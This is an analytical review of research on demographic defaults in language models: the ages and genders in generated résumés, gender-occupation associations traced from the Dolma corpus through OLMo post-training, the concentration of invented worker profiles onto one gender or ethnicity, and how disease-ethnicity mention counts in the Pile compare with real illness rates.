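The three differences probably come from a single assumption. A model writes in order, and the prompt requested the date of birth first. A later birth date makes a later graduation date more plausible and leaves fewer years for work. The finished résumé is internally consistent, so a reader would see no sign of the assumption.

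The researchers then had the same model score every résumé from 1 to 100. Older applicants scored higher, and age raised men's scores more than women's, so older men received the highest scores. Among younger applicants, women scored higher than men. Preferring more experience is reasonable, but the model had invented these applicants' experience.

The effect on scores was tiny. With occupation and name held constant, each extra year of age added 0.04 points, so being 1.6 years younger would lower a woman's score by about 0.06 points out of 100. Men gained a further 0.04 points per year of age, or 1.2 points over 30 years. Differences of this size would matter mainly to an employer who ranks many similar applicants strictly by score.

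A real applicant normally supplies her own dates, so the model does not need to assume them. The false default matters more when a model drafts a résumé from a few details or invents candidates for a test.

Newer models do not generally favour men when they screen résumés. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, a 2026 test of thirteen models, found that only GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men, by 1.92 percentage points, while ten of the other twelve favoured women, by 0.18 to 5.8 points. *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?* (2026) found that German résumés written by several families of models did not differ systematically by sex in length or in words for assertiveness and warmth. These results cover only sex, so they do not show whether newer models still portray women as younger than men.

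It is also unclear how far the 1.6 years are from the truth for these jobs. The gaps below are medians for the labour force and averages for the other groups.

| Group | Women younger than men by |
|---|---|
| American labour force, 2023 | 0.3 years |
| Résumés by GPT-4o mini | 1.6 years |
| Celebrities in Wikipedia images | 3.3 years |
| Licensed American physicians, 2024 | 6.3 years |
| Celebrities in IMDb images | 6.5 years |
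| American lawyers | 8 years |

The 54 occupations include cardiologist and cosmetic surgeon. If the age gap between male and female cardiologists is as large as the gap among physicians in general, a model that makes the women 1.6 years younger understates it. In an occupation where women are older than men, the same assumption gets the direction of the gap wrong. A fair test would compare the age gap in the résumés with the real gap in each of the 54 occupations rather than in the labour force as a whole.

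### Whether the media caused the model's default

Scimex reports that the sociologist Ana Macanovic, in a commentary published with the study, wrote that AI models both pick up biased perceptions of age and gender and actively reproduce them. The résumés support her claim that models reproduce these perceptions. GPT-2 is good evidence that models also pick them up. It learned from web text alone and had no post-training, so its link between men and age must have come from that text, not from images as the Science News headline *Biased online images train AI bots to see women as younger* suggests.

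The evidence that GPT-4o mini learned its assumptions about age from training text is weaker, because OpenAI has not published the training data and post-training could have added or removed such assumptions. The text analysis also found a different pattern from the one in the résumés. In the text, words with female associations also had young ones, whereas in the résumés, women were younger than men in the same job. A model could learn either pattern without the other, and it could learn the second from accurate statements about the ages of lawyers and doctors.

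The model's age gap of 1.6 years is smaller than any of the celebrity gaps, so there is no evidence here that the model exaggerates what it learned. However, the people and occupations differ too much for a firm comparison.

In Stanford University's *Researchers uncover AI bias against older working women*, Guilbeault says that secrecy about training makes it hard to pinpoint where the bias comes from, and that the cause is probably complex. The study suggests one possible contributor, that men outnumber women among Reddit users and Wikipedia editors, and proposes training on text from a more balanced group of writers. Training two otherwise identical models, one on each kind of text, would test whether this imbalance contributes to the bias.

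## Gender and occupation traced from the Dolma corpus to the OLMo models

Unlike OpenAI, the Allen Institute for AI publishes the training text of its OLMo models, along with the base model and the version from each stage of post-training. Researchers can therefore trace one default inference, the gender a model assumes for a worker when the prompt doesn't state it, from the training text to the finished assistant.

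In *How Far Can Bias Go?*, Thaler, Köksal and colleagues (2024) traced the link between gender and occupation from Dolma, a mostly English text collection, to the first OLMo model, which has 7 billion parameters and learned from 2.46 trillion tokens of Dolma. For each of 220 occupations, they sampled up to 100,000 documents and counted male words (such as "he" and "uncle") and female words in the sentences that named the occupation. Only 28 occupations appeared more often with female words than with male ones. The most female was homemaker, at 84.8%. Overall, women made up a smaller share in the text than in American labour statistics.

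The count is rough, because a gender word in the same sentence may not refer to the worker. "The nurse handed him the chart" counts as a male mention of a nurse. Sentences like this pull the count for each occupation towards the overall balance of men and women in the text. If that balance favours men, the count will miss some occupations that writers present as female. Some job titles, such as "model" and "driver", also have other meanings.

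### A score that rewards an even split

To compare the text with the models, Thaler and colleagues scored each occupation by its distance from an even split. They define the score as a total variation distance, which for two categories is simply

|p − 0.5|,

where p is the share of women. The score is 0 when men and women appear equally often and 0.5 when only one sex appears. They then averaged the scores of all the occupations:

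| Stage | Average distance from an even split |
|---|---|
| Dolma text | 0.25 |
| Base model | 0.35 |
| After training on example answers | 0.21 |
| After further training on preferences | 0.25 |

An average of 0.25 means that the more common sex gets 75% of the mentions in a typical occupation.

This score measures how far a model is from parity, not how accurate it is. If women hold 90% of the jobs in an occupation, a model that writes about women 90% of the time scores 0.40, while a model that writes about them 50% of the time scores a perfect 0 despite being off by 40 percentage points. The score also ignores direction. The Dolma text and the final model both average 0.25, but the text associates most occupations with men and the final model associates most of them with women. A test of accuracy would replace 0.5 with each occupation's real share of women.

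### From the text to the base model

Thaler and colleagues had the base model continue 23 sentence openings for each occupation, such as "On a typical day, the [occupation]". They used four settings for generating text and collected 50 responses for each combination of occupation, opening and setting. They collected the same number from each of the two post-trained versions, for a total of over 3 million responses. They kept only the responses whose gender words were all male or all female.

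The base model's ranking of occupations by share of women closely matched that of the training text, but the model wrote about women less often. Women's share was 2 to 16 percentage points lower than in the text in 21 of 22 occupational sectors, and 3 points higher in the remaining sector, cleaning.

Thaler and colleagues call this an amplification of the bias in the text, but it looks more like a uniform shift towards men. Exaggerated stereotypes would have raised women's share in the sectors that the text associates with women. Instead, women's share fell by 6 points in personal care, which is one of those sectors, and by 13 points among healthcare practitioners.

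Part of the shift may come from the researchers' decision to discard responses that contained both male and female words. Suppose every response contained two gender words, each with an independent 30% chance of being female. Then 49% of responses would be all male, 9% all female and 42% mixed. After the mixed responses were discarded, 9 of every 58 left would be female, or about 16%, although 30% of the words were female. The real effect is probably much smaller, since most gender words in a short response refer to the same person. But the researchers did not filter the Dolma sentences this way, so the two figures are not strictly comparable.

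### What post-training changed in the first OLMo

The Allen Institute post-trained the model in two stages. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learned to imitate example answers to requests. In direct preference optimisation, it learned from pairs of answers to the same request, one preferred and one rejected. The table gives the percentage-point change in women's share compared with the Dolma text.

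| Sector | Base model | After example answers | After preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life and social science | −5 | +32 | +52 |
| Architecture and engineering | −7 | +21 | +51 |
| Management | −6 | +18 | +44 |
| Healthcare practitioners | −13 | +19 | +37 |
| Farming, fishing and forestry | −16 | +5 | +24 |
| Construction and extraction | −7 | +5 | +10 |
| Installation and repair | −14 | −3 | +7 |

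A base model only continues text, so the researchers gave it sentence openings, whereas they gave the post-trained versions requests such as "Describe a specific person who is a/n [occupation]." Some of the difference between the base model and the first post-trained version may therefore be due to the wording of the prompts. The two post-trained versions received identical prompts, however, and women's share rose from the first to the second in all 22 sectors. Chen and colleagues had to compare GPT-2 XL with unrelated newer models, so this result is better evidence than theirs that post-training itself can shift the default towards women.

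The example answers do not explain the shift in any simple way. Male words made up 61% of the gender words that appeared with occupations in the answers. Thaler and colleagues suggest that the model wrote about more women because the answers were more balanced than Dolma. The figures for individual sectors fit this explanation poorly. Installation and repair leaned female in the answers (52%), yet it was the only sector where women's share fell from Dolma to the model trained on them. Computing and mathematics were 72% male in the answers, and women's share there rose by 18 points.

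Preference training can shift a model towards women even if the preferred answers mostly mention men. It raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, so if the rejected answers lean further towards men, training pushes the model away from men. Thaler and colleagues found such a difference in UltraFeedback, the preference data for this model. The average imbalance towards male words was 12.8% in the preferred answers and 20.4% in the rejected ones. Nothing in this kind of training stops the shift at an even split or at the real share of women, which may be why the final model overshot.

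### OLMo 3 at four checkpoints

In *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026) repeated the exercise on the 7-billion-parameter version of OLMo 3, a newer model family. They tested four checkpoints, or saved versions, of the model: the base model, and the model after training on example answers, after preference training, and after reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check.

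Each checkpoint wrote stories about people in 15 occupations, from carpenter to secretary, with or without a university education. In 9,600 stories, the prompt did not state a gender. Another language model, Flan-T5, labelled the gender of each character. Its labels were right for 90.5% of a separate set of stories in which the prompt had stated the gender.

The odds that the character was a woman were 2.31 times the base model's after training on example answers, 2.77 times after preference training, and 3.14 times after reinforcement learning. Odds 3.14 times as high would raise the share of women among an occupation's characters from 50% to 76%, or from 10% to 26%.

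The increase over the base model is clear, but the rise from stage to stage is less certain. The 95% confidence intervals overlap heavily, at 1.72 to 3.11 for the first stage and 2.14 to 4.62 for the last. The base model again received a different prompt, which ended with "The [occupation] is" for the model to continue. The three later checkpoints shared a prompt, and the odds rose by a factor of about 1.4 from the first to the last. Adding a university education to the prompt had a larger effect, doubling the odds of a woman.

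Gadhia and colleagues also looked for a cause in the roughly 2.1 million example answers. Female words were 7.7% more common than male ones (2.41 million against 2.24 million), but that surplus is too small to explain the change. A model that copied it exactly would write about women 52% of the time. The base model already made women the majority in several of the 15 occupations, so copying would have lowered women's share in those occupations. When Gadhia and colleagues counted only mentions of occupations, most leaned male.

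General counts of gender words also include many words unrelated to jobs. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) describe an intermediate set of 57,819 samples for training a related OLMo 3 model. Before filtering, its four most common characters were Natsuki, Monika, Sayori and Yuri, the schoolgirls in a video game. Chats about them would add many female words to a collection but no information about engineers or nurses.

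The audit by Gadhia and colleagues covers only some of the data that could have caused the shift. According to Ettinger and colleagues, the developers started this round of fine-tuning from a version already trained on a different set of examples, which contained long passages of reasoning, rather than from the base model. They also used answers from other companies' models. GPT-4.1 wrote replacements for older example answers, and in many of the preference pairs a large Qwen3 model wrote the preferred answer and a small one wrote the rejected answer. If the large Qwen3 model wrote about women more often than the small one, preference training would pass that difference on to OLMo 3. Gadhia and colleagues did not count gender words in the preference pairs, so this is only a possibility.

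### Why the two base models disagree

The first OLMo, before any post-training, wrote about fewer women than labour statistics show, while OLMo 3's base model wrote about more in nearly all of the 84 occupations from which Gadhia and colleagues chose their 15. If both results are right, the usual account, that post-training corrects or overcorrects a base model's bias towards men, does not hold for OLMo 3.

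The choice of occupations explains little of this. Gadhia and colleagues chose the 15 partly based on early tests, and deliberately included jobs that men mostly hold but the base model assigned to women. That probably inflates the surplus of women among the 15, but it can't explain the same surplus among the 84. Fourteen of the 15 are also on the list that Thaler and colleagues used.

The prompts differ much more. The first OLMo continued short, ordinary sentences that did not mention gender. OLMo 3's base model continued a paragraph introducing a personal narrative that would "fill in any missing details (for example: name, gender, ethnicity)" and cover the person's aspirations and challenges. On the web, a paragraph like this probably comes before a different kind of story than "On a typical day, the plumber" does, and listing gender among the details to fill in may itself encourage a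 less typical choice. Thaler and colleagues found that prompt type and generation settings explained less than 3% of the variation in women's share, but they compared neutral, positive and negative versions of similar prompts, so their result does not cover a change this large.

The training text is different too. After its main pretraining, OLMo 3's base model learned from another 100 billion tokens. About 57% of these came from synthetic collections, text mostly written or rewritten by other models, according to Ettinger and colleagues' list of sources. Some of this text was instructions with answers. If the models that wrote it favour women as Chen and colleagues found, OLMo 3 could have learned the same default before its official post-training began. However, most of the synthetic text was mathematics, code and questions with answers, which seldom call for inventing a worker. It is also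 possible that the pretraining text itself contains more women than Dolma did, since Gadhia and colleagues did not count occupations in it.

The prompts seem more likely to be the main cause, because Kazemi and colleagues found that models' assumptions about gender changed greatly with the type of request. This evidence is indirect, but a direct test would be easy because both base models are public and anyone could give each one the other's prompts. The test would show whether the surplus of women follows the prompt's wording or stays with OLMo 3, which would implicate its training text.

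### Whether post-training removes an association

Post-training clearly changed who appears in these models' stories. Whether it also removed the association between gender and occupation depends on which comparison "association" refers to. If post-training raises the odds that a character is a woman by the same factor in every occupation, women become more common in each one, but the odds ratio between any two occupations stays the same, just as it does when the ratio of mention rates is the same in every group.

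OLMo 3's stories come close to this pattern. Across the four checkpoints combined, the odds that a secretary was a woman were more than a thousand times the odds for a carpenter, a much larger ratio than 3.14. But the statistical model behind these figures assumes that post-training has the same effect on every occupation, so it cannot establish that post-training left the differences between occupations intact. The separate rates that Gadhia and colleagues plot for each occupation are better evidence, and they show that male-dominated jobs remain the least likely to go to a woman.

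In the first OLMo, the factor varied widely. Women accounted for about 19% of architecture and engineering mentions in the Dolma text and about 70% in the final model's responses. In installation and repair, their share rose only from about 23% to 30%. The association with men therefore disappeared for engineers but mostly remained for mechanics. Thaler and colleagues describe this as a persisting stereotype of "men's jobs", a description that fits manual work much better than the professions.

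A shift in who appears can also come with a change in how the model describes them. When Gadhia and colleagues stated the character's gender in the prompt, the base model's stories about women varied slightly more in content than its stories about men. After all the post-training, the stories about women varied less than those about men, by about half a standard deviation, because the stories about men had become much more varied and the stories about women had not. This difference largely disappeared when the prompt left the gender to the model.

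Kumar, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Redirected, Not Removed*, argue that post-training leaves stereotypes in place and only changes where they appear. They tested seven finished models with about 45,000 prompts, using seven types of task to cover nine kinds of bias, including gender, race and caste. Their score is the share of answers, excluding refusals, that match the stereotype. The table gives two of the models' average scores across all nine kinds of bias.

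| Task | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-5.4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Choose which of two people gets a role or resource | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| Choose the more plausible of two sentences | 0.16 | 0.70 |
| Write a short comparison or essay | 0.47 | 0.32 |
| Complete a sentence | 0.87 | 0.57 |
| Choose a group to fill a blank | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Choose how a story continues | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| Assign two people to two jobs | 0.48 | 0.07 |

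With differences this large, no single test can establish whether a model relies on a stereotype. The differences fit less well with the paper's own summary, that models resist stereotypes when a question is obviously about bias and reproduce them when it is not. Four of the seven models gave more stereotyped answers, on average, to the obvious questions (the first two rows) than to the indirect ones (the last four).

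Some of the tasks also measure recognition of stereotypes rather than default inferences. The instructions for assigning jobs are to go by "common societal perceptions", and the fill-in task is to pick the most logical choice from a list of groups. A model could score near 1 on either by recognizing the stereotype, even if it doesn't make that assumption when it writes about a nurse. The neutral score of 0.5 is also doubtful, because only one of the three continuations in the story task is stereotyped, so random answers would score about 0.33.

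Kumar and colleagues also did not test any base models, so they could not measure what post-training changed. Two studies of Meta's Llama models made that comparison, and both support the idea that post-training affects direct questions more than indirect ones. One of them, *Aligned but Blind* (2025), compares Llama 3 70B before and after post-training. Openly biased answers about race fell from 49.6% to 8.13%. But in a word-matching task where 50% would be neutral, the model linked "black" rather than "white" with negative words 64.1% of the time before post-training and 91.4% afterwards.

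The second result may have more to do with colour than with race. The researchers conclude that the post-trained model treats "black" and "white" as colours when the prompt is ambiguous, and English has many phrases in which black is bad, such as "black mark". When the prompts included racial names, the post-trained model's figure was 38.5%, on the other side of neutral. Post-training had apparently taught the model to avoid the association only when the prompt made clear that the subject was race.

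The other study, *Explicit vs. Implicit* (2025), includes gender and occupation among its subjects. It measures bias in two small Llama 3.2 models, with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters, at successive points during post-training. Bias in answers to direct questions fell steadily, almost to zero in the larger model, while bias in indirect tests stayed within the same range throughout. The OLMo models' stories fit neither pattern neatly, because their prompts never ask for an opinion about men and women, yet the default changed a great deal. The effects of post-training are therefore not limited to questions that are openly about bias.

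## Invented workers: when the majority of an occupation becomes all of it

An average for a whole sector, like those for the first OLMo, can hide differences between occupations. Suppose a model invents the same number of workers in each of ten occupations, and 30% of the workers are women. It may have written 30% women in every occupation, or only women in three occupations and only men in the other seven. Models often do something close to the second. About half of American housekeepers are Hispanic, so "Hispanic" is a reasonable guess about any one of them. But when researchers had four language models invent housekeepers, nearly all the invented housekeepers were Hispanic.

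### The best guess and the right totals

Let p be the real share of women in an occupation, and q the share of the time that a model answers "woman" when asked about an unknown worker. The model is wrong when it takes a woman for a man or a man for a woman, which happens with probability

p(1 − q) + q(1 − p) = p + q(1 − 2p).

In the earlier example, where 30% of the workers are women, the expected error rate is 0.3 + 0.4q, so the model makes more mistakes on average the more often it answers "woman".

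| How the model answers | Wrong about individuals | Women in its answers |
|---|---|---|
| Always "man" | 30% | 0% |
| "Woman" 30% of the time | 42% | 30% |
| "Woman" half the time | 50% | 50% |

Getting the totals right costs 12 percentage points of accuracy here, and never more than 12.5 in any occupation.

Always answering with the majority also exaggerates differences between occupations, even if the model has the real shares exactly right. If one occupation is 49% women and another is 51%, the model will invent no women for the first and only women for the second, turning a difference of 2 percentage points into one of 100.

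Models concentrate their answers even when describing an invented worker, where doing so gains no accuracy. Researchers call this mode collapse, which *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs* defines as over-concentration on the dominant patterns of the training data. The pattern a model favours is not always dominant in the world. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) mentions that Gemma models favour the name "Elara" and some other models "Elias", and neither is among the most common names of real people. *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?* (2026) reports that researchers first noticed mode collapse in language models after post-training came into use, and describes it as poorly understood.

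### One gender per occupation

The largest study of invented workers is *Generating the Modal Worker* (van der Linden, Kumar and colleagues, 2026). The researchers collected over 1.5 million profiles in 41 occupations from GPT-4, Gemini 2.5, DeepSeek V3.1 and Mistral-medium, all since superseded. They used the prompt "Generate a profile for:", followed by an occupation and "in the United States", and each profile included a name, age, gender, ethnicity and salary. They made every request in a separate conversation, so a model could not balance one profile against another, and compared the results with American labour statistics for 2023.

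For each occupation, they measured the share of profiles with the most common gender and the share with the most common of four racial and ethnic groups. The table gives the median of each share across occupations.

| Model | Most common gender | Most common racial or ethnic group |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 100% | 97% |
| Mistral-medium | 100% | 86% |
| GPT-4 | 99% | 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 89% | 62% |

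In a typical occupation, DeepSeek and Mistral gave every worker the same gender. Gemini varied more, but one gender still made up more than 90% of its profiles in 20 of the 41 occupations.

The majority gender in these false populations matched the real one in 137 of 164 pairs of model and occupation. It was reversed in the other 27, and 20 of those reversals replaced a male majority with a female one. Women are 23% of American chefs, but they made up between 59% and 100% of the chefs in each of the four models' profiles. Gemini had ten of the reversals, including software developers (20% women in reality, 85% in its profiles) and engineers (15% and 78%). Van der Linden and colleagues link Gemini's reversals to Google's efforts to make its output more diverse, a plausible explanation that they could not test.

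Salaries also varied too little within occupations. The models ranked occupations by pay fairly well, with correlations of 0.73 to 0.80. But in the occupations with pay figures for both sexes, the actual median gap is $7,592 a year in men's favor, while in three of the four models it was zero. The models seem to have learned a typical salary for each job and given it to everyone. Using one salary for a whole occupation removed a real pay gap between men and women, whereas using one gender exaggerated the differences between occupations.

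### Race and ethnicity

On average across all occupations and models, Hispanic workers were overrepresented by 17 percentage points relative to the labour statistics, and Asian workers by 12. White workers were underrepresented by 31 points and Black workers by 9.

A model that always picks an occupation's largest group will almost never invent a Black worker, because Black workers are the largest group in very few occupations. This can explain why so few of the invented workers are Black. Van der Linden and colleagues describe the result as near-erasure, with exceptions such as the security guards and bus drivers that GPT-4 invents.

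The shortage of White workers needs another explanation, because they are the majority in most occupations and majority answers would have increased their share. Part of it arises because a worker can be both Hispanic and White in the labour statistics, whereas fewer than 1% of the invented workers had more than one label. This is also why the four differences add up to −11 points instead of roughly zero. Van der Linden and colleagues estimate that the models fall 10 to 40 points short of the statistics on overlapping labels, depending on the occupation. Much of that gap would show up as missing White workers, so the true shortage is probably well below 31 points.

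The choice of labels cannot explain the results for biologists, though. In Mistral's profiles, the Asian share of biologists was 87 points too high and the White share 84 points too low. Extreme cases like this account for much of the average overrepresentation of Asian workers. At the median occupation, three of the four models underrepresented them by 3 to 4 points.

Gemini's results show why variety and accuracy need separate measurements. Its racial variety within occupations was close to that in the labour statistics, at 1.26 against 1.32 on a scale from 0 (everyone belongs to one group) to 2 (an even split among four groups). But the proportions were wrong. Gemini had the largest shortage of White workers of any model, 44 points at the median occupation, and it made 99.9% of housekeepers and 96% of cooks Hispanic.

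### Separating a shift from an exaggeration

To separate a uniform shift from stereotype exaggeration, van der Linden and colleagues fitted a curve for each model:

log-odds of women in the profiles = α + β × (real share − median real share).

The intercept, α, gives the model's share of women in the median occupation, where the real share is about 36%. If the model's share is higher or lower than that, the difference is the shift. The slope, β, measures how fast the model's share rises as the real share rises, and a slope that is too steep means stereotype exaggeration. The fitted curves imply the following shares of women:

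| | Real share 20% | Real share 36% | Real share 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 1% | 44% | 100% |
| Mistral-medium | 3% | 43% | 99% |
| GPT-4 | 7% | 47% | 97% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 12% | 28% | 67% |

All four curves are too steep, and three rise almost in a single step. In those three, the share of women among the invented workers passes one half when the real share is only about 37%. A shift in such a model lowers the point at which an occupation switches from nearly all men to nearly all women, rather than adding a few women to every occupation, as the term "uniform shift" suggests. That fits the result for doctors, who are 46% women in reality but became mostly women in three of the four models.

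The estimate for all the models combined, which puts women 6.1 points below their real share at the median occupation, is harder to accept. When the models are estimated separately, three put women above their real share (GPT-4 by 10.7 points, DeepSeek by 9.1 and Mistral by 6.9), and only Gemini puts them below it, by 7.6. The simple average of the four is about 5 points above the real share. Comparing the profiles directly with the labour statistics, occupation by occupation, also shows modestly too many women.

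The likely cause is the curve-fitting method, which gives less weight to outlying occupations. Gemini's curve implies 12% women for an occupation that is really 20% women, yet Gemini made 85% of its software developers women. The method largely discounted the occupations where Gemini departed most from the stereotype. An ordinary fit, in the paper's appendix, puts Gemini at 37% women in the median occupation, close to the real 36%. The very small p-values don't make the original estimate more reliable, because those in the appendix match a test of whether the share differs from 50%, not from 36%.

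The more reliable figures are the ones that don't depend on a curve: the share of the most common gender, the 27 reversals and the average differences by occupation. They are evidence of a moderate surplus of women and very strong concentration, but not of a general shortage of women.

### Closer to the stereotype than to the workforce

Chen and colleagues found a larger surplus of women in stories than van der Linden and colleagues found in profiles. Across the ten models in Chen's study, women were at least 80% of the characters in 35 of 106 occupations, while men were at least 80% in only 5. In every model, men made up less than 20% of the characters in the median occupation, compared with 47.3% in the labour statistics. Gadhia and colleagues likewise found a surplus of women in OLMo 3 in all but the most male-dominated occupations.

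Every model's ranking of the occupations matched people's stereotypes better than it matched the workforce. The margin was small for GPT-4o (a correlation of 0.57 against 0.54) and largest for Gemini 1.5 Pro (0.46 against 0.34). Chance is unlikely to explain a difference in the same direction for every model, but two features of the comparison may favour the stereotypes.

The human ratings come from a study published in 2003, while the labour statistics are about twenty years newer. Some of the ratings may have described the workforce accurately at the time, and models learn from decades of text. Comparing the models with labour statistics from 2003 would show how much of the "stereotype" is out of date. The ratings are also more detailed than the statistics. People rated "writer" and "author" separately, but the labour statistics have one figure for both, so they can't be used to check any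 difference a model infers between the two.

Image generators, like text models, give nearly everyone in an occupation the same gender, but they produce too few women overall, whereas text models produce too many. *Newer Is Not Fairer* (2026) tested four versions of Stable Diffusion on 20 occupations, with 100 images of each. The share of women averaged 20 to 31 percentage points below the workforce figure across versions, and at least 97% of the programmers were men in every version.

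### When a minority becomes the majority

For some attributes, models have gone further and made a small minority the default. *Measuring Stereotype and Deviation Biases in Large Language Models* asked four models to fill in details about people, including their sexual orientation. When the prompt contained only a name, GPT-4o mini described 93% of the people with men's names and 89% of those with women's names as gay or bisexual. The other three models also described most people as sexual minorities.

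The researchers suggest that online text mentions these identities more often than heterosexuality, and that human raters may have preferred answers that included them. The first would be reporting bias, since writers seldom mention that someone is heterosexual, just as they seldom mention that a banana is yellow, because readers assume it. The mention-rate formula shows that, in a population that is 7% gay or bisexual, reporting bias alone would produce a share of 93% only if writers were about 176 times as likely to state a minority orientation as a heterosexual one. But a factor of just over 13 is enough to make minority orientations the majority of those stated, and a model that always answers with the majority would then always choose a minority orientation.

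This would also explain why the default is so unstable. When a model gives nearly everyone the same answer, a small change in the prompt can change the answer for nearly everyone. When the prompt named a generation instead of a person, GPT-4o mini made 2% of baby boomers and 100% of millennials gay or bisexual. Younger Americans are more likely to identify that way, but most do not.

A different kind of request can remove the surplus. In *The Personality Trap*, Amidei, Ferreira and colleagues (2026) gave five models the answers to a personality questionnaire and asked them to invent a matching person, including the person's sexual orientation. Claude 3.5 Sonnet made 3% of these people sexual or gender minorities, and Llama 3.1 70B made almost none. In the earlier study, the same two models had made 89% and 80% of the men gay. GPT-4o produced 30% sexual or gender minorities from the questionnaires,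 while a small Llama model made every person a white heterosexual man. Both studies asked for the person's orientation, so asking for it cannot by itself explain the surplus.

Amidei and colleagues then changed the questionnaire answers to give the highest possible score for psychoticism, a trait associated with aggression and antisocial behaviour. The share of sexual and gender minorities in the invented population rose from 30% to 94% in GPT-4o and from 3% to 99% in Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The researchers know of no evidence for such a link in real people. This error is worse than getting the overall share wrong, because it associates a minority with an unpleasant personality.

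Asking for variety does not prevent connections like this. In *When LLMs Imagine People*, Cao, Thomas and Acuna Agost (2026) had twelve models write lists of 20 "diverse user profiles", 120,000 profiles in total, and measured how closely identity predicted occupation and other details. On their scale, 0 means no connection and anything above 1 is stronger than a conventionally large effect. Ethnicity and occupation scored 0.80 for GPT-4o and 1.37 for the newer GPT-5, while gender and occupation rose from 0.94 to 1.07. A list can thus include many ethnic groups and many jobs but still match particular jobs to particular groups. Cao and colleagues did not compare the profiles with real data, and identity and occupation are also connected in the real workforce, so high scores do not prove that GPT-5 exaggerates the connection.

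### Accurate, balanced or varied

As with the invented chief executives, the right target depends on the purpose. Both Gadhia and colleagues and van der Linden and colleagues use labour statistics for comparison, not as a target. At least three targets are reasonable. An accurate set matches the real population, a balanced set has equal numbers from each group, and a varied set covers many kinds of people whatever their real shares.

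Accuracy matters most when invented people stand in for real ones, as in a trial run of a survey or a simulated market. A researcher who wants to know what engineers think of a new tool will be misled by a sample with no women or one that is 78% women. Matching the total for each attribute separately is not enough, because a sample can have the right numbers of women and engineers and still be wrong if all the engineers are men.

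A balanced set is better for checking whether software treats men and women alike. An accurate sample of 100 engineers would contain about 15 women, too few for a precise comparison, while a balanced one would contain 50. The tester can still estimate the result for the real workforce by weighting each woman by 0.3 (15/50) and each man by 1.7 (85/50).

Someone designing a website may need variety instead, since one blind user among ten invented ones can reveal a problem that the other nine would miss. Drawing people at random in the right proportions doesn't guarantee variety. If 15% of engineers are women, a random draw of ten would include no women about 20% of the time (0.85¹⁰).

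The case for accuracy is weaker in fiction and illustration. Van der Linden and colleagues cite research in which people were less likely to imagine themselves in a profession where they saw nobody like them, and they allow that extra women in high-status jobs could be read as aspirational. That argument supports showing more female engineers, but not making every housekeeper Hispanic or every member of any occupation the same.

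A developer who needs accuracy can take a person's basic attributes from real data instead of having the model generate them. *Scaling Law in LLM Simulated Personality* (2025) describes a system that draws age, sex, education, occupation and income from census data, preserving the real correlations between them, and then has a language model write the rest of the profile. This avoids majority answers for those five attributes. The system still depends on the model's default inferences for anything the census data leave out, such as religion or sexual orientation.

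## Disease and ethnic group: why mention counts are not rates of illness

A patient's ethnic group can be legitimate evidence in medicine, because some diseases are much more common in some groups. In American survey data, 23.5% of Indigenous people have diabetes, compared with 8.6% of White people. A doctor might therefore reasonably test an Indigenous patient sooner, and a model with the wrong rates could give bad advice about when to test.

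*Cross-Care* (Chen, Gallifant and colleagues, 2024) is the founding study of whether models learn such rates. It compares how often diseases and groups appear together in training text, how language models rank the groups, and official health statistics.

### Counts in the Pile

One study searched the Pile, an 825-gigabyte collection of English text. For each of 89 diseases, it counted how often the disease's names appeared within 250 tokens of words for six racial or ethnic groups and three genders. White was the most frequently mentioned racial or ethnic group for 87 diseases. Comparable official figures existed for only 15 diseases. Among those, Indigenous people had the highest rate for ten and White people for one, heart attacks.

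This apparently severe distortion may come partly from using raw counts, which depend heavily on how often writers mention a group at all. Suppose a text collection mentions one group 10 million times, including 10,000 times near the name of a disease, and another group 100,000 times, including 400 times near it. The first group has 25 times as many mentions near the disease, but the share of mentions that are near the disease is four times as high for the second group (0.4%, compared with 0.1%).

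Health statistics divide the number of patients by the size of the group, but Chen, Gallifant and colleagues did not divide their counts by how often the text mentions each group. Their ranking would therefore put the most-mentioned group first for almost every disease, even if writers linked diseases to groups in the right proportions. The figure of 87 out of 89 is mainly evidence that "white" is a common word in the Pile.

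A count does help predict which group a patient with the disease belongs to. At the diabetes rates above, a country with 50 White residents for every Indigenous one would have about 18 White patients with diabetes for every Indigenous patient. The typical patient would be White even though Indigenous people had the higher risk.

Dividing by each group's total mentions would correct the ranking. The published table for the 15 diseases does not include those totals, but they cancel out in a comparison between diseases. If the text followed the real rates, Indigenous people would have more mentions relative to White people for diabetes than for heart attacks. They do, but other diseases don't fit:

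| Disease | Indigenous mentions per 100 White mentions | Real Indigenous rate divided by White rate |
|---|---|---|
| Mental illness | 15.5 | 1.1 |
| Diabetes | 10.1 | 2.7 |
| COVID-19 | 9.4 | 3.4 |
| High blood pressure | 6.2 | 1.1 |
| Heart attack | 4.5 | 0.9 |
| Coronary artery disease | 3.9 | 1.5 |

Kendall's tau between the two columns is −0.06 across the 12 diseases with usable figures, which is essentially no relation. (Of the other three diseases, two have fewer than five Indigenous mentions and one has an implausible Indigenous rate of zero.) For Black people relative to White people, tau is −0.13 over 13 diseases. For women relative to men, it is 0.38, so the text may contain some information about which diseases affect women more, though 13 diseases are too few to rule out chance.

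Even after this correction, the text is a poor guide to ethnic differences in illness, though this may be partly because of the search method. The search counted "white blood cells" as a mention of White people. The researchers tried software that could separate the meanings, but it was too slow for a collection of this size. Words for men and women are less ambiguous, which may be why the result for sex is better. A word for a group that appears within 250 tokens of a disease also may not describe anyone who has it.

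### How the models ranked the groups

Two model families in the study, Pythia and Mamba, were trained only on the Pile. To rank the groups for each disease, the researchers put each disease and group into ten sentences, such as "[disease] patients are usually [group]", and averaged the model's scores. The models' rankings had almost no correlation with rankings by actual rates of illness at any model size, up to 12 billion parameters. They were usually closer to rankings by mention counts in the Pile, especially for gender, though the models' top racial group often differed from the one mentioned most. The models' rankings were no better for diseases that the Pile mentions often than for those it mentions rarely.

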